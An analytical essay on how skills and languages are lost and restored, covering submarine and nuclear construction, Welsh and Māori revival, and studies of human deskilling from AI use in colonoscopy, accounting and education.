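Part of any difficult trade is *tacit knowledge*, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi described as knowing more than we can tell. A welder judges the molten metal by its look and sound and corrects her hand before she could explain why. Apprentices learn this by working beside someone who can already do it.

People also need real work of the right kind to keep their skills. France kept dozens of reactors running between 1991 and 2007 and inspected each thoroughly every ten years, but this didn't preserve the skills needed to build a new one. The Barrow shipyard built surface ships during its gap in submarine orders, which saved some jobs but did little to preserve submarine design skills. A skill can fade in the same way when a machine takes over the task.

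An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (2012) warns that design, construction, testing and management skills atrophy unless somebody deliberately maintains them. It recommends documenting lessons and using them on later projects. Documentation works well for lessons such as "finish most of the drawings before you start building", though organisations can still ignore them. It works less well for methods that even experts do not fully understand.

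When American weapons laboratories tried to resume production of Fogbank, a classified warhead material, most of the people who had made it had left and few records remained. Workers followed the old process as closely as they could, but the product was not right. After years of investigation, scientists found that the original process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which modern purification removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so nobody could have taught that part of the process to their successors, who had to reinvent it.

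An experienced workforce can disappear quickly. Suppose that when the last project ends, workers' ages are spread evenly between 25 and 60, everyone retires at 60, and 5% of the remaining workers leave for other jobs each year. About half are left after eight years, 24% after sixteen and 9% after twenty-four. After sixteen years, everyone who was over 44 when the last project ended has retired, including most of the people who led it. Those who remain were junior at the time and may never have led a project.

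Barrow's workforce fell by more than three quarters in much less than a generation, mainly because the work ran out. A generation is therefore too long to serve as a warning threshold for industrial skills, but it still marks a real limit. Until the last experienced workers retire, a company can try to rehire them and have them train others. After that, it has to find teachers elsewhere or work out the skills again. Britain could ask Electric Boat for help because the United States had ordered new submarines during the same years, but that kind of help won't be available if every country stops building them.

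With outside help, relearning seems to take about as long as one complete project, which was 10 to 17 years in these cases. That is two to four terms of office but less than a generation. The skill fades again if no second project follows. American officials estimated that the second reactor at Vogtle cost 20 to 30% less than the first, but when it was finished in 2024, the United States had no other large reactor under construction to employ the people who had learned to build it.

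### Paying to keep a skill or to rebuild it

RAND criticises the ministry for failing to allow for the cost of rebuilding the skills, but it does not conclude that Britain should have avoided the gap in submarine orders. It says that both keeping the skills and letting them go have costs and benefits.

Spread over the eight years between keels, the Astute's £1.35 billion overrun comes to about £170 million a year. At an assumed £50,000 a person, that would have employed 3,400 people, more than the yard had left. If lost skill caused only a quarter of the overrun, that quarter would still have paid for a core team of about 840. But those people would have needed submarines to work on. The ministry expected seven Astutes to cost about £9 billion, or £1.3 billion each, so building an unneeded submarine to preserve their skills would have cost almost as much as the whole overrun.

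It is much cheaper to bring forward an order that will be needed anyway. The extra cost is mainly interest. If something costs *C* and the interest rate is *r*, ordering it *t* years early adds

*C* × ((1 + *r*)^*t* − 1)

France could have halved the 16-year gap by approving an EPR in 1999. At 5% interest, spending €3.3 billion eight years early would have cost an extra €1.6 billion, or 22% of the later €7.2 billion overrun. If the reactor had cost twice the estimate, the extra would have been about €3.2 billion, or 44%. Both figures are below the 53% upper limit for the effect of lost skill, but the second leaves little margin, and a reactor begun in 1999 would have had its own first-of-a-kind problems. The case for ordering early is stronger if several more reactors will follow, because each would benefit from the preserved skills.

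The difficulty is political, because in 1999 a minister would have had to defend building a reactor whose electricity France did not need in order to prevent an overrun that would embarrass someone else fifteen years later. Companies make a similar calculation. At Flamanville, some contractors thought the recruitment and investment EDF wanted were excessive, partly because they saw no prospect of further orders. Folz therefore recommended a stable, long-term construction programme to give companies a reason to train people.

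France is now trying to provide one with a simplified reactor, the EPR2. In August 2026 EDF received permission to prepare a site for two reactors at Gravelines on the Channel coast, according to Euronews' *EDF authorised to prepare site for two new nuclear reactors* (2026). Hervé Guillou, who used to run the French submarine builder Naval Group, reviewed the programme and found it on track, as Deye (2026) reports in *EDF : le programme nucléaire des EPR2 sur la bonne voie*. The final investment decision was due by the end of the year, a few months before the 2027 presidential election.

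## Bringing back a language: Welsh and Māori

After Britain lost its submarine designers, it could borrow some from the United States. Neither Welsh nor Māori has a large community of speakers abroad to borrow from. Children normally learn a language from their parents, so if one generation of parents switches to English at home, the next has little to pass on. If any kind of loss can become irreversible in a single generation, the loss of a language should.

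### Where the chain breaks

The American sociolinguist Joshua Fishman built the standard scale of language endangerment around this chain. The scale, set out in his *Reversing Language Shift* (1991), has eight stages, and the eighth is the worst.

| Stage | Who uses the language |
|---|---|
| 8 | a few isolated, mostly elderly people |
| 7 | an active community, but one past the age of having children |
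| 6 | families and neighbours of all ages, so children learn it at home |
| 5 | people who also read and write it, without official support |
| 4 | schools that provide compulsory education |
| 3 | local workplaces |
| 2 | local public services and media |
| 1 | universities, national media and government |

Fishman thought stage 6, in which families pass the language on at home, was decisive. Welsh has a television channel, university courses and a parliament that debates in it, but if families stop speaking it at home, teachers have to teach it from scratch to every new class of five-year-olds.

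If Welsh speakers have families of the same size as everyone else, two Welsh-speaking parents have to pass the language to all their children, and couples with one speaker to half of theirs, to keep the share of speakers constant. In the 2011 census, about 82% of three- and four-year-olds with two Welsh-speaking parents could speak Welsh, as could about 45% of those in couples with one speaker. These rates are 18% and 10% below what is needed. Schools therefore have to produce one or two new speakers for every ten in the previous generation, and the new speakers have to pass the language on as reliably as the old ones did. Without schools, the share of speakers would fall to between 55% and 73% of its present level after three generations.

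### Welsh from 1921 to 2021

| Census | Speakers aged three and over | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 922,100 | 37% |
| 1951 | 714,700 | 29% |
| 1981 | 503,500 | 19% |
| 2001 | 582,400 | 21% |
| 2011 | 562,000 | 19% |
| 2021 | 538,300 | 18% |

Wales opened its first state Welsh-medium primary school, which teaches mainly in Welsh, at Llanelli in 1947. The first such secondary school followed in 1956. Since the 1990s, other state schools have had to teach Welsh at least as a subject. Nobody set a date at the start for restoring the language. The schools lasted through 14 British general elections before Wales gained its own legislature in 1999, and then through seven Welsh elections. If each election had carried a 10% risk of ending the effort, its chance of surviving all 21 would have been about one in nine. It probably helped that every new school gave several hundred parents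 a reason to defend it.

The fall in the number of Welsh speakers between 2011 and 2021 came mainly from children, according to the Welsh Government's census bulletin. The share of 5- to 15-year-olds reported as speakers dropped from 40.3% to 34.3%, even though the share of pupils studying Welsh as a first language rose from 19.8% to 21.7%. The drop was largest in places such as Blaenau Gwent and Newport, where few people speak Welsh and most children learn it only as a school subject. The number of people who could speak, read and write Welsh fell by only about 1,400, while the number of speakers fell by 23,700. Many of the children who account for the drop had probably never spoken much Welsh, and their parents, who often fill in the form, may have judged their ability more strictly after months of lockdown. By the same reasoning, some of the growth recorded before 2001 probably came from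 children who spoke little Welsh.

Many children also stop counting as Welsh speakers when they grow up. In 2011, about 40% of school-age children were reported as speakers. In 2021, only 27.5% of 16- to 19-year-olds, who had been 6 to 9 in 2011, called themselves speakers. Students moving in from England account for part of the difference, but the loss is large enough that a count of schoolchildren poorly predicts the number of adult speakers.

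The national figures make the position of Welsh look better than it is, because fewer speakers live in neighbourhoods where most people speak it. The share who do fell from about 32% in 2011 to 27% in 2021, or from roughly 180,000 people to 145,000, although some of that fall comes from neighbourhoods where the proportion of Welsh speakers dropped below half. Cardiff gained about 6,000 speakers over the same decade. Warburton (2026), in *Welsh language policy should focus on Y Fro Gymraeg*, argues for concentrating on the traditional heartlands. Fishman's scale supports this, since people in those areas can still use Welsh with their neighbours, whereas a pupil in Cardiff may use it only at school.

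### A million speakers by 2050

In 2017 the Welsh Government adopted *Cymraeg 2050*, a strategy to reach a million Welsh speakers by 2050. It also aimed to teach 40% of each school year group in Welsh by then and to double the share of people who use the language daily. After the census showed fewer Welsh speakers than a decade earlier, the minister kept the targets for total speakers and daily use, according to Swansea Bay News' *Census reveals fewer people now speak Welsh than a decade ago*.

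The strategy runs for 33 years, which is about eight terms of office or a little over one generation. To get from the 2021 figure to a million by 2050, Wales would have to add about 16,000 speakers a year. It added about 7,400 a year in the 1990s, its best recent decade, and has lost speakers since 2001. About 92,000 of the speakers counted in 2021 were 65 or older, and most of them will have died by then.

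In 2025 the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, passed the Welsh Language and Education Act, which made the target of a million Welsh speakers law. The act also sorts schools by how much Welsh they teach, requires some Welsh in all of them and creates a national institute for learners. Labour had led every Welsh government since 1999 but lost power in May 2026 to the nationalist party Plaid Cymru, under Rhun ap Iorwerth. A change of ruling party often endangers a long repair, but Plaid Cymru wanted to revive Welsh more than Labour did.

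The Welsh Government's *Miliwn a Mwy* ("a million and more"), a draft strategy of 1 December 2026, proposes that at least half of Year 1 pupils, aged five and six, attend Welsh-medium schools by 2050. Price (2026) reported in *Anger as MS shares plan to 'break manifesto promise'* that campaigners called this a broken promise, because the governing party's manifesto had applied the 50% target to all pupils. The two targets are fairly close. If the Year 1 share rises steadily from about a quarter today and the children stay in Welsh-medium education until 16, about 45% of all pupils will be in it by 2050 and half by about 2055.

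The promise of a million Welsh speakers is the harder one to keep. About 28,000 children are born in Wales each year, so even half of them would add only 14,000 speakers a year. The rest would have to come from English-medium schools and adult classes. Making Welsh-medium schooling compulsory would raise the number faster, but Mark Drakeford, then first minister, ruled it out in 2022 because it would "alienate" sympathetic people, according to ITV News' *Census 2021 revealed* (2022).

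Governments can also reach a target by counting differently. The Welsh Government's *Chief Statistician's update* (2022) gave the Annual Population Survey's estimate for 2020–21 as around 884,000 Welsh speakers, while the census found 538,300. *Cymraeg 2050* uses the census, according to the Welsh Language Commissioner's *2021 Census*. If a later government switched to the survey, the count would be most of the way to a million without any new speakers. The draft strategy comes with a proposed code for describing people's ability in Welsh, which might make the count harder to manipulate.

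The Welsh Government's draft budget would cut funding for the Welsh Language Commissioner, who regulates language services, by about 9%, from £3,511,000 to £3,212,000 (Price, 2026, *Cuts to Welsh Language Commissioner 'go against Plaid manifesto' according to campaigners*). The cut comes from a government that was elected partly to support Welsh and has renewed the target. However, the government has accepted all the latest recommendations of a commission on Welsh-speaking communities (Stubbs, 2026, *Welsh Government sets out plans to create more opportunities to speak Welsh*).

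### Māori grandparents and preschools

Māori, or *te reo*, was the main language of New Zealand before the country became a British colony in 1840. Schools then taught in English and often punished children for speaking Māori. After 1945 most Māori families moved from the countryside to cities, where neighbours and employers spoke English. According to widely quoted surveys, about 90% of Māori schoolchildren could speak the language in 1913, 26% in 1953 and under 5% in 1975. By the 1970s only about a fifth of Māori were fluent, most of them middle-aged or older, which is close to Fishman's stage 7.

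In 1982 Māori communities opened the first *kōhanga reo*, or language nest, a preschool where older speakers used only Māori with small children. The children could learn the language there even though many of their parents could not speak it. Someone who was 20 in 1945 was 57 when the first nest opened, and could perhaps teach for another twenty years. A language can therefore still have native teachers for one more generation after parents stop passing it on. The point of no return here is closer to two generations than to the generational horizon of 25 to 30 years.

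Parliament made te reo an official language in 1987 and replaced that law with a stronger one in 2016. The number of nests grew to more than 800 in the early 1990s and has since roughly halved, although no government decided to close them. Since 1982 New Zealand has held fifteen general elections, and the party leading the government has changed six times.

In 2019 the government set three targets for 2040: 85% of New Zealanders would value te reo, a million people would speak at least basic Māori, and 150,000 Māori aged 15 or over would use it as much as English. The 2023 census found that about 214,000 people, or 4.3% of the population, could hold an everyday conversation in Māori, up from 186,000 in 2018. Growth at that pace would bring the number to about 310,000 by 2040, though the census standard is stricter than the target's "basic". The share of Māori who speak the language fell from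 about a quarter in 1996 to under a fifth in 2023, partly because many more people now identify as Māori.

### What changed after 2023

The coalition that took office in 2023, led by the National Party, promised to give English priority in the names of public bodies and in official communications. It later moved to restrict extra pay for civil servants who speak te reo. The Crown argued that these policies would not significantly affect its support for te reo. The Waitangi Tribunal (2025), a permanent commission that examines alleged breaches of the 1840 treaty between the Crown and Māori chiefs, rejected this argument and found that all three policies breached the treaty's principles. It called for their reversal and for clearer duties in the 2016 act.

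The Crown may be right on the narrow question of transmission, since few families choose their home language because of ministry signs. Cuts in education matter more, because losing a teacher means losing the classes she would have taught over the next thirty years. Scoop's *Tribunal Grants Urgent Inquiry* quotes critics who say the government took $30 million from te reo teacher training and stopped te reo books reaching Year 1 classrooms.

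Parliament also made English an official language in August 2026. The New Zealand Legislation page for the *English Language Bill* says that the status and use of te reo will not change, and the justice minister told RNZ (2026) that the bill "wouldn't be the top priority". The 1987 recognition of te reo has thus survived, but the practices that gave it some effect have been easier to withdraw. Reuters' *New Zealand's ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) reports that the coalition lost its majority in November 2026 and needs the centrist Opportunity Party to stay in power, so what happens next is uncertain.

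The effort depends less on ministers than most of the repairs described so far. *Ngāi Te Rangi welcomes Waitangi Tribunal finding on government's te reo policies* (RNZ, 2025) reported that the tribe, which brought one of the claims, intends to promote te reo whatever the government does. Families can speak Māori at home without government funding. If revival reaches stage 6, it becomes something like natural recovery, but until then it needs paid teachers.

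### How many speakers are enough

Physicists have modelled language decline since 2003, when Daniel Abrams and Steven Strogatz proposed a simple equation. Let *x* be the share of people who speak the minority language, *s* its status on a scale from 0 to 1, and *a* a measure of how strongly people follow the majority. The share then changes in proportion to

(1 − *x*)·*s*·*x*ᵃ − *x*·(1 − *s*)·(1 − *x*)ᵃ

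where the first term is people taking the language up and the second is people giving it up. Abrams and Strogatz estimated *a* at about 1.31. With *x* at 17.8%, the share grows only if *s* is above 0.62, so Welsh would need more prestige than English just to hold its ground. In fact its share has fallen by only about one percentage point since 1981.

*Agent-based model of competition in a social structure* (2008) describes a related model that matched Welsh data from 1900 to 1980 and forecast further decline, but the number of speakers rose for the next twenty years. The paper assumes that groups rarely lobby for or against a language, but in Wales they had been doing so since the 1960s. Such models project past conditions forward, so they are better at showing what happens without a repair than at judging a repair.

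The 2003 equation also treats each person as speaking only one language, whereas almost every Welsh speaker also knows English. Seoane and Mira's review, *Modeling the life and death of competing languages* (2017), reports that later work gives bilingual people a decisive role. *Bilingualism beyond a transitional state and its societal stability* (2023) describes a model that separates learning from parents from learning as an adult. That model still predicts that one language takes over unless somebody intervenes to change the conditions. None of these models gives the number of learners or households that would be enough, so an estimate can't go much further than the family arithmetic above.

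By that standard Welsh is roughly holding steady. In 2021, 18.2% of three- and four-year-olds could speak it, compared with 16.5% of adults aged 20 to 44, the group that includes most of their parents. But some of those children learned it at nursery, and the figures don't measure how much people use the language.

### Whether the revived language is the one that was lost

Only a little over half of Welsh speakers use the language every day. Mansfield (2026) reports in *Calls for stronger action to boost use of Welsh in communities* that the Welsh Language Commissioner, Efa Gruffudd Jones, wants stronger efforts to increase everyday use. A teenager who writes good essays in Welsh and talks to her friends in English has a real skill, but it does not restore the everyday use that a village lost when its families stopped speaking Welsh.

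Whether reviving a language makes up for its loss depends largely on what people valued, as with any repair that offers a substitute. If they valued Welsh or Māori only as a way to be understood, nothing was lost, because almost all speakers also know English. People who learn the language at school can recover its songs, its literature and the meaning of place names, but a local dialect may be gone for good once its last speakers die. School also cannot give back the experience of growing up in the language. Māori children raised in English after the war lost that permanently, even if their grandchildren speak Māori.

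School Welsh is more than an imitation. Languages change in every generation, and nobody now speaks exactly the Welsh of 1921. Telling learners that their Welsh is second-rate gives them another reason not to use it. If a woman who learned Welsh at school speaks it to her baby, the child grows up as a native speaker, whose Welsh differs in accent and vocabulary from the Welsh that families passed down without a break. The revived language is therefore a partial substitute in the first generation and may be a nearly complete one in the second.

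### One generation to lose, three to restore

People in New Zealand often say that a language takes one generation to lose and three to restore. The saying is right about how fast a single family can lose a language, but it was too pessimistic about the Māori and the Welsh as whole peoples. The share of Māori schoolchildren who spoke Māori fell from 90% to under 5% in about 62 years, more than two generations, although the last part of that fall, from 26%, took only 22 years. In Wales, the share of people who spoke Welsh took 60 years to halve.

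It is too early to test the second half on Māori, because three generations from 1982 would end between 2057 and 2072. The Welsh effort, counted from 1947, is in its third generation and has slowed the decline without reversing it. Hebrew had no native speakers in the 1880s and became the everyday language of a large community in about two generations, but many of its new speakers were immigrants with no other language in common. Welsh and Māori speakers already share English, so revival depends on their choosing to use a language they could do without.

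Restoration also may not end after a fixed time, although the saying suggests it does. At the Welsh transmission rates of 2011, it would never end, because schools would have to make up a shortfall in every generation. The first children of the language nests are now in their forties, and many have children of their own. The number of those children who speak Māori at home is a better guide to whether the repair can finish than the number of people who know some basic Māori in 2040.

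## Skills lost through the use of AI: what has been measured

Welsh and Māori declined because people stopped using them, and skills at work can decline the same way. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill because a tool or another party does the task. Researchers have begun to measure it in people who use AI, mostly in studies lasting from a few minutes to a few months. Studies this short can detect a drop in how well people perform without help, but not how long recovery takes.

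Three losses can follow when AI takes over a task. A doctor who has read scans for twenty years may get worse at it once software reads them for her. A student who always has an AI to ask may never learn to read scans. A hospital where no senior doctor still reads scans unaided may lose the ability to teach the skill. Recovery times will differ because the doctor has to relearn a skill she once had, the student has to learn it from scratch, and the hospital first has to find a teacher.

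*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, treats the doctor's decline in skill as the easiest of these problems to fix, at least in principle, by restoring the practice that AI displaced. It is also the easiest to notice, because earlier assessments show that she could once do the task, whereas no such record exists for a student who never acquired the skill.

### Colonoscopy without the software

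The best-known study of a fading skill concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of doctors' skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres used it on some dates and not others, so the same doctors still did many examinations without it.

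The main comparison covers only the examinations without AI. The doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the software arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though the true fall could be small. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

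A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other changes that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the four centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the new patients may have differed in other ways. The doctors may also have hurried, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking.

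Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, fell by 12.1 points, while the two centres that started at around 22% fell by less. The rate fell by 15.1 points for the five female doctors and by 2.9 for the 14 men. Nobody has explained this difference, and a few doctors' results may simply have moved the average.

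A further reason for doubt is that in the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they found before it was introduced. Deskilling could explain this if it lowered detection more than the software raised it. But a change in patients or workload would explain it at least as well, and would also account for part of the fall in the examinations without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

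Even if AI did cause the decline, lack of practice is an odd explanation for it, because the doctors did 648 examinations without AI in the second period, not many fewer than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide alone. If so, their habits of attention have changed, and this might reverse much faster than forgetting.

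*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so the Norwegian percentages in the table are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

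| Group | Before AI | Without AI, during the period of use | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% | not measured |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | not measured | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | not measured | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the software. This is plausible, but nobody has observed it. As the gaps in the table show, neither study measured both a loss and a recovery in the same people.

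The Norwegian result also has less reassuring explanations. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to depend on it. A lasting fall of about five percentage points would still be within the margin of error for these doctors. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the group was gaining experience throughout, which could hide a loss of skill.

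The same difficulty affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline and the strongest doctors improved. A commentary on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a reassuring signal. The evidence for deskilling is also very limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one, although the claim now appears in most articles on the subject.

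### An accounting firm that removed its software

Employers seldom remove software that works, so researchers rarely see how people manage without it. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an exception at a northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. The firm lost a specialised program rather than AI as the term is now used, so the case is only indirect evidence about AI. It is still the fullest account of what happens when staff who have relied on automation lose it.

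The program handled fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, whose value a company writes off over many years. In the firm's country, the amount written off each year can differ between a company's accounts and its tax return. Someone has to track the difference, and a mistake can grow for years before anyone finds it. From 2008 the program calculated both amounts, filled in the tax form and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, and it almost never went wrong.

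The accountants gradually stopped checking the program. One recalled pasting its answers straight into replies to the tax office. The program could explain its calculations, but they rarely looked at the explanations. The firm made one employee responsible for following changes in the rules and teaching the others, and only encouraged the rest to attend outside courses. One accountant often stopped listening during the internal training because the program would apply the new rules anyway.

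In 2015 managers replaced the program with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's IT. Neither they nor the accountants had realised how much the old program did, so the accountants could not tell the managers which functions the new system needed.

Staff now had to do the calculations in spreadsheets, and they could no longer work out some of the write-offs or report them correctly. When the head of the unit asked where certain figures in a tax report came from, an accountant cited the old program's report. Nobody recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax figures, because the program had always done so and the staff did not know it was necessary. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets did not match. The employee responsible for the rules had left soon after the change, so the firm had to pay the program's makers to trace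 the error and produce correct reports.

The accountants rebuilt their skills partly by studying the program they had lost. They could still open old client files in an offline version, so they copied its tax form into spreadsheets and worked backwards from the results to the rules. They also read tax law, asked colleagues in other departments and solved example cases together. Managers arranged courses at the chamber of commerce, made attendance compulsory this time, and had staff write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the program was removed, their skills were clearly improving. The firm then tried to automate some of the repetitive work again.

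Two years is the closest figure this literature has to a measured restoration time, and it is rough. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 16 people, only four of whom had lost skills themselves, and did not test anyone. Skills that are improving may still be below their earlier level. How long the firm used the automation is also uncertain. The figure is seven years in the 2023 article but more than a decade in an earlier one on the same firm, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018).

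According to the earlier article, one of the accountants had done the work by hand before the program arrived and had forgotten how, while another had started afterwards and had never learned. A much faster recovery by the first would have been good evidence about relearning, but neither article compares the two.

The firm also had a lot of help. The program's makers still understood the work, much as Electric Boat still knew how to design submarines when Barrow did not. The head of the unit was highly proficient, the tax rules were written down, and the old files contained correct answers. Working backwards from results to rules is feasible with a program that follows fixed rules, but it would be much harder with a modern AI model, whose developers cannot fully explain how it reaches an answer.

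It is debatable whether the firm needed the skill. The accounting manager told the researchers that profit margins were so thin that automation was the way forward. But he also valued the return to manual work, because staff who understood the figures could notice when one looked wrong. For seven years or more, the accountants had been legally responsible for reports containing figures they could not explain.

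We know about this case largely by luck. Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, told Athow (2025, *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI*) that they learned of the removal from a side remark, and that companies are usually reluctant to discuss such failures. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that organisations wrongly expect human abilities to return once they switch a system off. His main support is the same accounting firm, so the argument adds little independent evidence, but he does show how rarely anyone checks whether those abilities return. Amazon's abandoned hiring tool received wide coverage for its bias against women, but there is no independently verified account of how the company's recruiters worked after it was gone.

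### Skills that people never learn

Experimental evidence is better on learning than on forgetting, because a researcher can randomly give half a class an AI and test everyone an hour later. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran such an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. During mathematics practice, one group could use GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot, a second could use a tutoring version that gave hints prepared with teachers' help and avoided giving away the answer, and a third had no AI.

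Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more problems during practice than the group without AI, but scored 17% lower on an exam they then took unaided. Pupils with the tutoring version did far better than the group without AI in practice and about as well in the exam. The 17% gap is a loss of learning from particular lessons and does not show that the pupils' general mathematical ability had fallen. But if the same thing happened in every lesson for years, they would leave school knowing much less.

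The tutoring version removed most of the harm but did not clearly improve exam results. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), this is typical so far. Limiting an AI to hints or questions can prevent losses in later unaided work, but researchers have not yet shown that it is better than having no AI.

Adults can also finish a task without learning from it. In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic published a randomised trial in which 52 software engineers used a programming library that was new to them. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that half of them were prompted to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code.

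*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of such research, reports the difference as 0.74 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average engineer in the AI group would rank at about the 23rd percentile of the group without AI. The effect is large, but the trial was small and covered only a single session. The engineers might have caught up if they had kept using the library at work.

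In other experiments, performance dropped too suddenly for lost skill to be the cause. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes participants who solved twelve fraction problems with an AI and then had to do three more without it. They solved fewer of the last three than people who had never had the AI, and skipped more. Across experiments with 1,222 participants, the effect was strongest among those who had asked the AI for answers rather than hints. People don't forget how to do fractions in ten minutes, so the participants had probably lost patience or were adjusting to a sudden change. More people also seem to have dropped out of the group without AI, perhaps those who found the problems hardest, which may explain part of the gap.

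In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, 11% fewer than the 3.86 solved by those who had not asked. But participants chose whether to ask, and weaker puzzlers presumably asked more often. The researchers tried to adjust for initial ability statistically, but this is less reliable than assigning help at random.

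Some studies find no harm. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people who had used AI to diagnose a problem did no worse afterwards without it, and those with less education did modestly better. However, the follow-up questions were about the same problem, so participants could have done well just by remembering the AI's answer. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

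These results suggest that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it. The Turkish experiment supports this most directly, since pupils learned less with the chatbot that gave answers but not with the version that gave hints. It covered only a few lessons, so it is at best a rough guide to what happens to a child who has AI throughout school.

### Longer studies without a test of skill

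Two recent studies followed people for longer but provide weaker evidence. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute in three waves over six months. The share of respondents who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. Accuracy ranged from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 47.8% on the hardest. This difference between easy and hard problems does not show that anyone became less able, though people sometimes read it as a decline. The waves had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, not all of them the same people, and the study had no comparison group.

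*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 42 professionals in a North American hospital system that had introduced AI for planning radiotherapy. Planning became 15% faster, but some staff said they approved plans too quickly and that their intuition was "rusting". Clinicians also described losing manual skills.

These reports deserve some weight, since specialists may notice a change in their own judgement before it shows up on any test. But people can misjudge their abilities, particularly when they fear losing them. In a survey of American health workers cited by Scientific American, 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through reliance on AI. To show that the skills themselves had declined, Ehsan and colleagues would have needed to ask the staff to plan some treatments without AI at the start and again a year later.

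### The ability to train successors

Hardly anyone has measured how AI affects the ability to train successors, which is part of capacity as defined at the beginning. *When AI performs, what remains?* concludes that most of the evidence concerns individuals, while effects on organisations are largely inferred.

The inference is reasonable because beginners in many trades learn by doing simple work beside an expert, and AI can now do much of that work. Matt Beane, who studies how people learn at work, said in *The AI Deskilling Paradox* (Communications of the ACM) that AI makes senior programmers faster but can harm younger ones, who benefit from working with experts. He thinks this risks losing future expertise. Joona Ruissalo, another author of the accounting study, made a similar point to Athow, that juniors who mostly check an AI's output have fewer chances to learn on the job. If firms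 also hire fewer juniors, they will have fewer people to train.

The accounting firm continued to hold training sessions, but they depended on one person, and her colleagues had little reason to listen. Counting the sessions would have made the training look adequate until she left. Counting filled posts would have been just as misleading in the German science departments after 1933.

An organisation could train a few beginners without AI and measure directly how long they take to become competent. This is expensive, and few employers would want to slow down their recruits to find out. Companies could more easily track how many of their staff can still do a task unaided and have taught it to someone else in the past few years. If only one or two remain, their resignations can end the firm's ability to teach the task.

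### How much faster relearning is

People who have lost a skill through disuse usually relearn it faster than they first learned it. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured this in 1885, using himself as the only subject. He timed how long he needed to memorise lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and timed how long he needed to memorise the same lists again. He called the difference *savings*:

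savings = (first learning time − relearning time) / first learning time

After one day, relearning the lists took him about a third less time than learning them had. After a month it still took about a fifth less, although he could no longer recite them. A person can therefore fail a test completely and still retain something that makes relearning faster. This is a reason not to treat the accountants' helplessness in 2015 as proof that they had lost everything they once knew.

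Ebbinghaus's results are a poor guide to how professional skills fade, because he memorised syllables and learned them only just well enough to repeat them. Skills that people have practised for years generally last longer, though some parts of them fade faster than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014, after years in which automation had done most of their flying. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures.

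This is bad news for the professions that use AI most, since AI takes over thinking more than hand movements. A doctor whose software has marked polyps for five years can probably still steer the camera. It is less certain that she still searches the screen as carefully, but because she has thousands of earlier examinations to draw on, she should relearn to detect polyps unaided much faster than she first learned.

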